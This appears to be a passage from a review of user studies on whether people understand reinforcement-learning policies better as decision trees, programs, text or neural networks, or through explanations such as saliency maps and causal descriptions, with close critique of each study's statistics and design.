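Fifteen people filled in an online questionnaire about a tree, a rule list and a network. For each, they traced the policy in five sample states and predicted its action. They then rated it from 1 to 7 on statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow". The researchers also recorded how long each set of five predictions took.

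Ratings differed clearly between the formats (F(2,28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001). The F statistic is the ratio of the variation between formats to the variation that the formats don't explain, and it would be close to 1 if the format had no effect. Participants rated both the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network.

The result for time was just as clear. Friedman's test, which ranks the three formats for each person from fastest to slowest, gave Q(2) = 26 and p < 0.0001. With 15 people and three formats, Q can be at most 30, which happens only if everyone has the same ranking, so 26 means the rankings were very similar across people. People were significantly faster with both the tree and the rule list than with the network.

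The participants in the cart-pole study made 225 predictions in total, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many were correct. Someone who misreads a tree can still finish quickly and find the task easy. Misreading probably doesn't explain the whole result, because people were more accurate with trees in the 2019 experiment, but that experiment involved different people and a different kind of model. The cart-pole study alone shows that people preferred the tree and the rule list and worked through them faster, but not whether they understood them better.

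### How the simplified network affects the result

Silva and colleagues also replaced the network that had learned to balance the pole with a sample network in the questionnaire, because they judged the original too frustrating for participants. The sample network's weights were reduced to two values, which made the arithmetic much easier. After the questionnaire, they showed participants the original, and participants consistently said they would have abandoned the task if given that network.

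This simplification biased the time result against the researchers' hypothesis. People were slower with the network even though it was easier than the real one, so the gap would presumably have been larger with the original weights laid out in the same way.

The ratings are harder to interpret. Reducing the weights to two values removes most of the information about how much each input matters, and the paper doesn't report whether the simplified network could still balance a pole. If it couldn't, its actions may have looked strange. Participants who agreed that "The decision-making process does not make sense" might then have been correctly judging a bad policy, while the tree and the rule list worked.

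The way the researchers drew the original network matters as well. The supplement describes it as exceptionally complicated to use "even with no activation functions and no hidden layer". An activation function is the step between layers that bends the numbers, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Without it, a network amounts to one weighted sum for each action, like the linear MountainCar policy, however many layers the drawing has. When there are just two actions, choosing the higher score is the same as checking the sign of the difference between them. The whole policy therefore fits into one line:

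```
push right if  w1*position + w2*velocity + w3*angle + w4*rotation + c > 0
```

Otherwise it pushes left. A person with a calculator could find an action with four multiplications and four additions, so the network that participants said they would have abandoned is mathematically a rule with five constants. The diagram was at least part of what put them off. The same network written as one line of code might have done much better, at least on time, which undermines reading the study as a simple comparison of trees with networks. Readers would still have to solve for its thresholds, as they do with the linear MountainCar policy.

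### Studies with no network to trace

In some later studies, people read a tree or a set of rules, but nobody saw a network's weights. These studies can show whether people can follow a particular explanation, but not whether it's easier to follow than the weights.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, translated parts of a network into short logical conditions. They ran a trained policy and recorded the state and one neuron's response at each moment. They then fitted a small decision tree that predicts the neuron's response from the state. Each path through this tree is a list of conditions joined by "and", which the researchers call a logic program. In one program for a simulated running robot, the conditions are that the vertical velocity of the robot's front tip is at most -1.959 and that the angle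 of its back shin is at most -0.256. A logic program describes when a neuron responds in a certain way but, unlike a programmatic policy, does not directly give the policy's action.

The researchers mainly wanted to know which kinds of network are easiest to interpret, and they favoured the neural circuit policy, which has few connections between its neurons. In a human study, accuracy averaged 64.8% for neural circuit policies and 60.3% for the other networks, and satisfaction scores were 0.971 and 0.814. The accuracy difference of 4.5 percentage points is smaller than the spread reported for either average (6.5 and 5.3 points), so it's weak evidence that people understood neural circuit policies better. The study also compared networks only with other networks, so it doesn't show how much a readable program helps.

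The logic programs are also often wrong about the state. When the policy is running, the researchers infer the program from the neuron's response without looking at the true state, so a person could read the program perfectly and still be wrong about what the robot was doing. In a task where the policy swings a pendulum upright, only 47% of the conditions in the inferred programs were true for neural circuit policies, and between 24% and 30% for the other networks. Accuracy was better in the more complex tasks, at roughly 50% to 60%.

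Wang and colleagues themselves used the extracted rules to study a driving policy with eight neurons to interpret. They suspected from the rules that three were unimportant. Two of these responded mostly to the car's speed, which has little to do with staying in lane, and the third had no clear link to the state. The researchers then removed the neurons one at a time. After removing any one of the three, the car still covered at least 97% of the route without a crash, compared with 29% or less after removing any one of the other five. This is a better test of understanding than working out an output, because the researchers used the rules to make a correct prediction about the network. But they had designed the method, and the result comes from only one policy.

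The two Ms. Pac-Man studies are closer to the worksheet experiment, since participants traced a complete policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* describes four trials for each of its 30 participants, or 120 answers in total. Its method builds the tree from states that seem to lie on the boundary between two of the network's actions, using one state for each pair of actions. Nine possible actions make 36 pairs, so the tree learns from 36 states.

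In a worked example, the reader compares feature 12 (about 8,494) with a threshold (about 14,173) and takes the left branch. Two more similar comparisons lead to "action 7". People with training in reinforcement learning would probably find this easy, so even a score far above the 11% expected from guessing among nine actions would mainly show that they can compare numbers.

The researchers planned to measure accuracy, response time and trust, but they report no results for any of these in the main text. They still claim in the abstract that the method substantially improves human understanding of the agent. Showing that improvement would require a comparison group without the tree.

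ReShap, by Qian and colleagues, had 50 participants, so the two papers can't be reporting exactly the same data. But they use the same game, almost the same task and the same kind of trust scale, and both have authors surnamed Qian and Zhao. It is safest to treat them as one line of work instead of two independent confirmations.

The paper with 30 participants also credits its tracing task to a "policy interpretability protocol" from Kohler and colleagues, who used a program's running time and size as substitutes for human effort and tested no people. The Ms. Pac-Man study turned the protocol into a task for participants, so the citation adds no earlier evidence from people that the task measures understanding.

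### From one action to behaviour over time

Tracing tests measure how much work it takes to find one output, and by that measure small trees have an advantage over small networks. Finding one output is the whole task for a classifier, but a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the state that determines the next one. Silva and colleagues asked about five separate states, while a good run of cart-pole lasts 500 steps.

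In principle, a person could trace a whole run by repeating the procedure, but mistakes accumulate quickly. In the worksheet experiment, people got 77% of actions right with the tree and 60% with the network. If their mistakes were independent, they would get five actions in a row right only 27% of the time with the tree (0.77⁵) and 8% with the network. The real decline would be somewhat slower, because some people are consistently more careful than others. In the same experiment, 64% of people got both tree questions right, compared with the 60% expected if mistakes were independent.

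The reader would also have to calculate how the cart and pole move after each push, which the policy doesn't describe, whether it's a program or a network. Someone who reads the code perfectly but doesn't know the physics can't tell whether the pole will stay up.

On the other hand, people may be able to predict behaviour without tracing anything. If a reader notices that a cart-pole program always pushes towards the side on which the pole is falling, they can guess that it will keep correcting the pole's fall, even if they predict a few single pushes wrongly. Programs are supposed to offer this kind of understanding, but a tracing score can miss it. To test for it, researchers could explain the physics, give people a policy and a starting state, and ask where the cart will be after 100 steps or what would make the pole fall.

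## Experiments that show the same policy in different formats

In the worksheet and cart-pole experiments, the tree and the network were separate models, so people's results could depend on what each model computed as well as on how the researchers presented it. Writing one policy in several formats removes that uncertainty because every reader has the same information. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) did this with a simulated self-driving car, and one of its formats was a program.

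### One driving policy in four formats

The car drives along a three-lane highway among other vehicles. Its policy is a full decision tree with three levels of tests, for a total of seven tests and eight end points. Tambwekar and Gombolay took it from a collection of 200 driving policies that people had specified for earlier research. A learning algorithm might have produced a less tidy policy, with tests that no driver would think of.

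Each participant saw the policy in one of four formats:

- a tree diagram
- a program, made of if-else statements in pseudo-code (code meant for reading, not for running)
- basic text, a paragraph that a template generated from the tree
- modified text, the same description in simpler words and with indentation

Anyone who follows the rules correctly gets the same answer from all four.

The 231 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They took 18 minutes on average and earned $4. They first watched a one-minute video of the car. Some saw it reach a finish line and others saw it crash, although the same policy was driving in both cases.

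Participants then watched four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose what the car would do next from five options, such as "move right and speed up" or "none of the above", and rated their confidence. In a second round, they answered the same four questions with the policy in front of them. At the end, they rated the policy for usefulness, ease of use and trust, among other things.

This task was harder than tracing a list of numbers because participants had to work out from a moving picture where the other vehicles were. Each option also described a sequence of actions, so participants might have had to apply the policy more than once. The task comes closer than the worksheet experiment to testing whether people can predict behaviour over time, though only for the next few moments.

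### A score that mixes accuracy with confidence

Tambwekar and Gombolay counted correct answers, but they also calculated a score for how much each person improved. A right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as -1. They multiply this by the person's confidence, which runs from 0.2 for "not confident at all" to 1 for "extremely confident". They add up the four results for each round and subtract the first total from the second:

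score = total with the policy - total without it

Suppose someone answers like this:

| Question | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, confidence 0.4: +0.4 | right, confidence 0.8: +0.8 |
| 2 | wrong, confidence 0.4: -0.4 | right, confidence 0.6: +0.6 |
| 3 | wrong, confidence 0.6: -0.6 | right, confidence 0.6: +0.6 |
| 4 | right, confidence 0.2: +0.2 | wrong, confidence 0.4: -0.4 |
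| Total | -0.4 | 1.6 |

The score is 1.6 - (-0.4) = 2.0. Possible scores range from -8 to 8. A person would score -8 by going from four right answers to four wrong ones with full confidence each time.

The score rewards confidence in correct answers and doubt about wrong ones, which is sensible if people will have to decide when to rely on the car. But it can rise without any improvement in prediction. A person who gets all four questions right both times goes from 1.6 to 3.2 if their confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Someone who gets all four wrong both times also gains 1.6 if their confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The score therefore needs to be read alongside the number of correct answers.

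### Better predictions with the tree, better ratings for the text

People predicted the car's actions more accurately with the tree than with either text. Tambwekar and Gombolay estimated that people with the tree got 1.257 more of the four questions right than people with the modified text, and 1.138 more than people with the basic text. The standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would typically vary if the experiment were repeated, were 0.374 and 0.355. People also scored higher with the tree than with either text when correct answers counted in proportion to confidence.

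On the improvement score, the tree was 2.517 points ahead of the modified text (standard error 0.558) and the program was 1.414 points ahead (standard error 0.555). Both differences were statistically significant. The written results include no significant advantage for the program in the number of correct answers, so some of its lead on the score may have come from participants' confidence.

It is less clear whether people did better with the tree than with the program, because the written results don't test that difference directly. Subtracting one estimate from the other puts the tree 1.103 points ahead. If the groups were about equally large and equally variable, the standard error of this difference would also be about 0.56. The lead would then be about twice its standard error, which is on the usual border of significance (p ≈ 0.05). Four formats make six possible pairs, and the difference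 would no longer be significant after correcting for six tests. This experiment therefore doesn't establish that the diagram is easier to follow than the code, though it may well be.

People rated the modified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program, even though they predicted worse with it than with the tree. They rated the program harder to use than any of the other three formats. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats.

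The estimated gaps in usefulness were 47.6 between the modified text and the program and 29.1 between the modified text and the tree. These are not points on the questionnaire, because Tambwekar and Gombolay transformed the ratings mathematically before analysing them. The direction of each gap is meaningful, but its size is hard to interpret.

Some comments suggest why people disliked the program. One person wrote that it made them "second guess" their first choice, and another called it "functionally useless" for the task. A participant who saw the tree as a diagram said it helped them focus on the other vehicle that mattered most to the car's decisions, which is the kind of general understanding a programmatic policy is supposed to give.

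People who saw the car reach the finish line in the opening video had a significantly better attitude towards it than people who saw it crash, but the two groups' understanding scores did not differ significantly.

### Who benefited from the tree and the program

Only 46 of the 231 participants said they had any computer-science experience, or about 12 per format. The other 185 may never have read an if-else statement. Tambwekar and Gombolay found that experience changed the results, but their figures are easy to misread.

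The estimates reported for people with little experience are -2.160 for the tree and -1.436 for the program, both relative to the modified text. The first estimate cannot mean that these people scored 2.160 points lower with the tree than with the text. They made up 80% of the sample, so experienced people would have had to score about 21 points higher with the tree for it to be 2.517 points ahead on average. Scores run from -8 to 8, so no two can differ by more than 16.

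The figures make sense as adjustments to the main estimates. On this reading, 2.517 and 1.414 are the leads over the modified text among experienced people, and the negative numbers are how much smaller the leads were among everyone else:

| Format | Lead over modified text, experienced people | Lead over modified text, inexperienced people |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2.517 | 2.517 - 2.160 = 0.357 |
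| Program | 1.414 | 1.414 - 1.436 = -0.022 |

The standard errors fit this reading. The tree's lead has a standard error of 0.558, almost as large as the adjustment's 0.611, which is expected if the lead was estimated from the small experienced group. If it was estimated from the inexperienced group, or from everyone together, its standard error should be less than half the adjustment's.

The estimate of the tree's lead in correct answers probably also describes a smaller group. With about 58 people per format, a standard error of 0.374 would require the widest possible spread of scores, with half of the people getting all four questions right and the other half getting none.

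The paper doesn't state how experience entered the calculation, so this is an inference. If it is correct, the experiment's main result changes a good deal. About a dozen experienced people per format would have done much better with the tree, and somewhat better with the program, than with the modified text. For the other four fifths of the participants, the program would have been no better than the text and the tree only slightly better.

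Experience also raised the program's ratings relative to the texts. For usefulness, the reported estimates compared with the program are -14.12 for the basic text and -19.69 for the modified text, meaning that the texts' advantage shrank as experience rose. The results for ease of use and attitude point the same way. These findings fit the explanation that code suits people who have learned to read it, but they rely on self-reported experience, and Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest using a short quiz in future.

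### Missing comparison groups

No participant saw a neural network, so the experiment compares the four readable formats only with one another. It also had no group that answered the questions a second time without an explanation. Some people may have improved just because they had already seen the clips and had more time to think. This affects all four formats equally, so the comparisons between them are still fair, but the experiment can't show how much any one format helped.

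For trust and intention to use, Tambwekar and Gombolay name the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two ratings from the same person. But each participant rated only one format, so the comparison needed a test for separate groups, such as the similarly named Wilcoxon rank-sum test. Tambwekar and Gombolay may have just written the wrong name.

The paper's check of whether ordinary regression was suitable also appears to be reversed. A p-value below 0.05 on a normality test is normally a reason not to assume bell-shaped errors, but the paper reports such values for the measures on which it used regression, and values above 0.05 for the two on which it avoided regression. Regression often works reasonably well even when errors aren't bell-shaped, so this alone is not a reason to reject the findings.

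The data are also older than the journal article. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) had reported the same estimates from 231 people by January 2023. That version accidentally swaps "before" and "after" in its definition of the score, which could confuse anyone trying to reproduce the calculation.

### The same rule in different logical forms

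A diagram differs from a paragraph in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference helps. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, used text throughout and changed only its logical structure. Take a car that merges left when the left lane is clear and there is a vehicle in front or on the right. These three descriptions of the rule are equivalent:

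- The car merges left if the left lane is clear and there is a vehicle in front, or if the left lane is clear and there is a vehicle on the right.
- The car merges left if the left lane is clear and there is a vehicle in front, on the right, or both.
- The car merges left if none of these is true: there is a vehicle on the left; there are no vehicles in front or on the right.

The first description is in "disjunctive normal form", a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions joined by "and". Researchers often assume this form is the easiest to read, and Booth and colleagues expected people to do best with it.

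Twenty-five people recruited at MIT each answered 60 questions in about an hour. The questions covered highway driving, sorting casualties in an emergency and a hand game called chopsticks. For each question, participants saw a situation and a rule, laid out as an indented list, and had to say whether a character would take a particular action. Some characters behaved badly on purpose, such as one that would merge left when there was a vehicle in the way, so people couldn't answer by assuming that it drove sensibly.

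People were right 92.6% of the time and took an average of 32.5 seconds per question. Disjunctive normal form made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.594), time (p = 0.739) or confidence (p = 0.472), but the subject matter had clear effects on all three. Most people found the hand game hardest, and some blamed the arithmetic it required. People took longer to answer questions about longer rules and were less confident, but rule length had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.946).

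People made more mistakes when the rule negated a whole group of conditions, as "none of" does (p = 0.046). They also took longer with rules built from nested decisions (p = 0.025), where each step checks one condition and the result determines the next step, as in nested if-else statements and decision trees. These results suggest that code can be hard to understand, but the evidence is weak. Booth and colleagues tested eight features against three measures, so about one of the 24 results would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

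The finding about negation has more support than the one about nesting. In interviews, 23 of the 25 participants said that "none of" was especially hard. Psychologists had also shown by 1972 that people judge a single negated statement more slowly. A program generator could avoid the problem by rewriting "none of A or B" as "not A and not B" without changing the policy.

Logical form may matter more in general than it did in this experiment. Accuracy was 92.6%, which left little room for any form to do better. Equivalent descriptions of a policy can also differ enormously in length, and Booth and colleagues had dropped two forms after early trials because the rules became so long that participants were unwilling to engage with them. The experiment therefore compared only forms that people were prepared to read.

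Earlier experiments compared formats that differ more visibly, but for classification, not control. According to Booth and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that 51 people without expertise did best with decision tables, ahead of trees and written rules. Two other studies, both with experts, found trees more interpretable than rules. The three studies measured interpretability in different ways, and one relied only on how understandable people thought the models were. Still, none of them suggests that written rules are easier to interpret than a diagram or table of the same size.

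### Describing only the differences

If a policy mostly does what people already expect, it may be quicker to describe only the exceptions. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this with a character that moves through a 20-by-20-square maze. Participants first memorised the policy of another character, Alice, who moves up in the lower half of the maze and down in the upper half, and stays put if blocked.

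Participants then predicted the main character's moves from two kinds of decision tree. A "complete" tree gives an action at the end of every branch. A "contrastive" tree gives an action only where the character acts differently from Alice, and otherwise marks the action as the same as hers. For each policy, the researchers made one tree of each kind, and both matched the policy in at least 99% of the positions they tested. They generated the policies at random from simple rules instead of training them.

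The trees also came in two sizes. Small trees had three levels of tests and four or five end points, while large trees had five levels and nine or ten end points. Every participant answered eight questions, one for each combination of tree type and size, and never saw the same policy twice. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

| Size of the trees | Faster tree | Accuracy with complete tree | Accuracy with contrastive tree |
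|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | 86% | 80% |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete (p = 0.004) | 83% | 72% |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | 84% | 92% |
| Both large | Complete (p = 0.00007) | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. (For the last row, the main text gives p = 0.007, but the appendix gives 0.00007, which fits the reported test statistic.) People also found complete trees easier whenever those trees were small. The contrastive trees never had a significant advantage, even when they were about half the size of the complete ones. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind took extra effort. They expect contrastive trees to do better against complete trees much larger than those that fit on the screen.

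Programs can save space in a similar way, by calling a named procedure that the reader is supposed to know instead of spelling out every step. In the scheduling programs of Hu and colleagues, for example, each branch ends in the name of a standard dispatching rule. Such a program can look very short and still take a newcomer a long time to apply. A factory planner who has used the standard rules for years would probably find it much easier than participants found Alice's policy, which they had learned only minutes earlier.

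Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 participants for failing the practice questions twice, so the accuracies in the table come from the 59% who could use a small tree after brief training. In the worksheet experiment, which had no such filter, people using a tree answered about 77% of the questions correctly, and each question had only two possible answers.

### Names and nesting in machine-written programs

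Two programs that behave identically can also differ in readability, for example because of their variable names or because one nests its "if" statements more deeply. Tambwekar and Gombolay tested only one version of their program, so their results can't separate the effects of its style from those of code in general.

Variables in distilled policies often have uninformative names because the training software stores the state as a numbered list. The MountainCar policy printed by Kohler and colleagues uses `s[0]` and `s[1]`, which anyone who knows the task can change to "position" and "velocity" in a few seconds. But nobody knows what to call "feature 13" in the Ms. Pac-Man trees. Names can also distort a comparison between formats. If one group gets a program with clear names and another gets a network whose inputs are labelled x1 to x4, part of any advantage for the program may come from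 the names.

Nesting is harder to fix than names. The results of Booth and colleagues weakly suggest that nested decisions slow readers down. If they do, policies that come from decision trees would be affected, because each level of the tree becomes another "if" inside the previous one. The driving policy has only three levels, but a balanced version of the 340-leaf MountainCar tree would have eight or nine. Writing a separate rule for each leaf removes the nesting, but each rule then has to repeat all the conditions on its path, which would turn the balanced tree's 339 tests into about 2,900.

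Another way to avoid nesting is to train a policy as a flat list of rules from the start. Silva and colleagues trained such a list for the cart-pole task, but it scored lower than their tree.

Machine-written policies also have features that a programmer would probably avoid. Their conditions are often weighted sums with constants that no person would choose. They may repeat a long branch just to change one number, as the racing program of Verma and colleagues does. They can also contain thresholds that can't be reached, as in the linear MountainCar policy, where the threshold is beyond the car's top speed at some positions.

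Researchers could test how much these peculiarities matter by giving one group a program exactly as the search produced it and another group a version that a programmer had tidied up without changing its behaviour. If the second group did much better, tidying programs after training could remove some of the difficulty people have with programmatic policies.

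## How well people predict neural policies they watch or have explained

People who supervise a neural policy, such as factory engineers or safety drivers, learn what to expect by watching it, perhaps with a display that explains its decisions, rather than by calculating its outputs from its weights. If code makes controllers easier to understand in practice, people who read the code should predict a policy better than people who watch it or receive such explanations. The experiments below had no group that read code, but they provide a baseline for that comparison by measuring how well people predict a policy they have watched and how much an explanation helps.

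### Heat maps and reward bars

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed experiment. Its 124 participants at Oregon State University had never taken a course in AI. They watched a neural policy play a simple strategy game in which a tank had to attack one of four objects. Before each of 14 decisions, participants clicked on the object they expected the tank to attack, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. They then saw what the tank did and, except in the control group, an explanation of the decision.

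One group received saliency maps as its explanation, which are heat maps of the parts of the input that matter most to the network. The researchers made them by changing one object at a time, for example altering its health by 30%, and colouring it more brightly the more the network's expected reward changed.

A second group saw reward bars, which split the expected reward for each possible attack into parts. Suppose the policy estimates that attacking a large fort would gain 80 points from damage to enemies but lose 50 from damage to allies, while attacking a small fort would gain 50 and lose 10. The totals are 30 and 40, so the policy attacks the small fort, and the bars show that it avoided the large one because of the risk to allies. A third group saw both maps and bars.

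None of the explanations reliably improved prediction overall. Anderson and colleagues did not test the total number of correct predictions, because they thought opposite effects in different situations would cancel out. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group was right without any explanation. At four others, no group did better than guessing. Accuracy did not improve in any group as people saw more decisions.

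At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group the most accurate. This is weak evidence that explanations did harm. If explanations made no difference, these groups would still come last and first at about one decision in 12, and, if the decisions were independent, at three or more of the 14 about 10% of the time. The researchers think that some people had too much information to process. That is plausible, since one participant with both explanations weighed several factors and got the answer wrong, while another with none picked the weakest enemy and was right.

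Reward bars seemed to help people most when predicting how the policy would treat enemy tanks. The policy ignored an enemy tank unless it was the only enemy on the map, even when the tank was threatening a friendly city. This may be because none of the six reward types covered damage to an enemy tank. Of the 19 people who predicted one of these decisions correctly, 13 had seen reward bars, but that was only about one in five of the roughly 60 people who saw them. A readable program might state the rule for ignoring tanks in one line.

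People given both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions of how the agent chose its targets than the control group did (p = 0.005). Eight participants noticed that the network greatly overestimated the risk of hurting its allies, and all eight had seen reward bars. An explanation can therefore improve someone's description of a policy without clearly improving their predictions.

The saliency maps in this experiment had a more basic limitation for prediction because they showed the size of the change in expected reward but not its direction. A bright fort on the health map means that the fort's health matters, but it doesn't show whether the policy is more likely to attack healthy forts or damaged ones. Code shows the direction in a "greater than" sign or in the sign of a weight.

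*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also found no benefit from saliency maps. People predicted a neural Pac-Man player's moves about equally well from the maps and from plain screenshots. Researchers may read too much into the maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed published interpretations and found many that no experiment could disprove, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

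### Explanations that name causes and dangers

Explanations in words have done better. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested 120 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, split equally among four conditions. Participants watched five clips of an agent playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. In three conditions, they could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next.

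The answers in the main condition came from a causal model, which combines a diagram of which quantities in the game affect which others with equations fitted during training. For example, the explanation for building supply depots instead of barracks was that the agent needed more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The researchers had to draw the diagram by hand.

A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" one and a wrong prediction none, for a maximum of 16:

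| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal explanation | 10.20 |
| List of relevant quantities | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

The gain of about 2.4 points over video alone was statistically significant (p = 0.006 in the table of comparisons, though the text swaps this value with another), but the gain from the more detailed version was not (p = 0.097). The video-only average looks very poor because answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, but people rarely chose that answer. When Madumal and colleagues counted it as wrong, people given causal explanations averaged 10.90 (68% correct predictions) and people given only video averaged 8.47 (53%).

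Those figures are harder to compare with chance, because the paper leaves unclear whether "I don't know" was one of the three options participants had. If it was, guessing between the other two would be right 50% of the time, and people who had only watched the agent had learned almost nothing useful for the test. If all three options were actions, guessing would be right 33% of the time, and watching helped quite a lot. The difference between the groups is the same in either case.

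Participants did not report the difference, so researchers relying on their ratings would have concluded that the explanations failed. Participants did not rate their understanding of the agent significantly higher with causal explanations than with video alone (p = 0.497), nor their trust in it.

StarCraft was also a favourable test for this method. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers used the causal model to predict the agent's actions. It was right 91% to 95% of the time in StarCraft, depending on the type of equation, but only 58% to 70% in MountainCar. Explanations based on such an inaccurate model could lead people to wrong predictions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used StarCraft again, with 30 people, but had them make predictions only as a prompt for writing their own explanations, so it doesn't confirm the gain.

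In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) found a larger gain in a simpler setting. An agent had to reach a green square in a room with coloured shapes, some of them dangerous, and could go up or down at a fork. The researchers trained an extra model for each source of reward to estimate how strongly that source influenced the agent at each point. Software compared these estimates along the two routes and generated a sentence saying, for example, that going down would take the agent past "dangerous blue obstacles" and that going up felt safer.

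The 81 participants each made three predictions. The first one didn't count, because the researchers chose the dangerous shape only after the participant had answered, so that the answer was always wrong. This made sure that everyone had something to learn. The numbers who got both remaining predictions right, worked out from the reported percentages, were:

| What participants saw after each episode | Both predictions correct |
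|---|---|
| Sentence about dangers and the goal | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average expected reward for each route | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heat map of expected rewards | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| The correct answer, with no explanation | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The difference between the sentence and no explanation was barely significant. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p ≈ 0.04 for these counts, and one more mistake in the group of 21 would have raised that to about 0.10. The sentence's advantage over the heat map and the average rewards was not significant.

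The sentence also told people which colour to avoid, the one fact they needed, while everyone else had to infer it from the agent's route. The average rewards and the heat map described the same preference, but few people used them. When justifying their predictions, 71% of participants who received the sentence referred to the kind of information it contained, compared with 28% for the average rewards and 21% for the heat map. A program could state the danger just as plainly with a line such as "if the next square is blue, turn back", but if it expressed the same rule as tests on unnamed coordinates, it might help no more than the heat map did.

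The extra models are only an approximate guide to the policy. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues added up the estimates to predict the agent's actions, the predictions were right 72% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83% where at least one influence was strong, so the explanations are probably most reliable near a danger or the goal. Elsewhere, someone who relied on the explanations might predict worse than someone who just watched the agent.

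### Choosing which moments people watch

A long video can consist mostly of situations in which the controller's choice hardly matters. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposed showing people only the moments when it matters a lot. The paper calls a state critical if the best action has a much higher expected reward than the average action. On an empty road, three steering choices might have expected rewards of 10, 9 and 8, so the best beats the average by only 1. If the car ahead brakes suddenly, the expected rewards might be 10, -20 and -20, so the best beats the average by 20.

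The researchers trained two neural policies to steer a simulated car and stopped training one early. The two crashed about equally often, but the less-trained policy failed in some simple situations that the other handled. Sixty people each saw both policies in ten critical states, ten random states or a minute of ordinary driving. They then said how likely they would be to take control in various traffic situations.

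People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. A separate test found that the effect of policy quality depended on what people had seen (p = 0.005), which is stronger evidence than a significant difference in one group but not the others. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

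Participants in Huang and colleagues' study could tell which policy needed more supervision without knowing which way either would steer. The study did not ask them to predict actions, and for a safety driver, judging how much supervision a policy needs may be more useful. The result also makes an ordinary one-minute video of a neural policy a weak baseline for code. A researcher who wanted to compare the two fairly would choose the clips carefully.

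*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared a tool that lets viewers search an agent's behaviour for themselves with a fixed set of highlight videos. Participants had to find the event that triggered a fault. Eight graduate students used the tool and five watched the highlights, too few to estimate the tool's benefit reliably.

### Recent experiments on explanations

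Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended explanations to more complicated policies, but much of it addresses other questions. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people saw a map on which a team of agents had failed to complete a task, read an explanation of which conditions were missing, and made a prediction about a second map. They answered more questions correctly with the new explanations than with an older kind. Because the study compared two kinds of explanation, the gain over watching alone is unknown.

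The wording of a question can also change what it measures. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated rescue mission in which participants chose the agent's next move "according to the explanation". A participant could answer this correctly by following the explanation, even if it was false. The paper also reports that decision trees distilled from the agents' behaviour matched it with 83% to 100% accuracy. Mistakes in such a tree could carry over into any explanation based on it.

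*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) used a task less like prediction. It divided 70 people into a group with explanations and a group without, and asked them to identify what in the agent's surroundings had caused it to fail. This resembles debugging, where a readable program might have its greatest advantage, but neither group was given a program to read.

### Playing alongside a policy

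People can also get to know a policy by working with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with two artificial partners. Players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only limited hints, so they must work out what a partner means by each hint. One partner was a neural policy trained to play with unfamiliar teammates, and the other followed rules a programmer had written. Participants played with both but did not know which was which.

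Scores did not differ significantly between teams with the neural partner and teams with the rule-based partner, but people clearly preferred the rule-based one. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that people found the neural partner unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked it even when the team scored well. The researchers also collected ratings of how interpretable each partner seemed.

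Participants never read the rules. They judged the two partners only by their behaviour, which differed, so this result is not evidence for programmatic policies. A neural network that played exactly like the rule-based partner would presumably have been just as popular, and writing the neural partner's policy as code would not have changed its hints.

The experiment also didn't test prediction. People who call a partner unpredictable may have trouble anticipating its moves, or they may just disapprove of them. Team scores are indirect evidence of how well people predict a partner, since good play depends partly on anticipating its moves, but the scores also depend on how well the partner plays. Two partners could produce equal team scores even if one played better and was harder to predict.

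Later research suggests that behaviour explains much of the preference. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes an experiment with 241 people in which measures of the partner's behaviour, such as how varied its actions were, predicted preferences better than the team's score did. SmartBot, one of the rule-based players in the experiment, uses conventions common among human players, so people might find it easy to anticipate.

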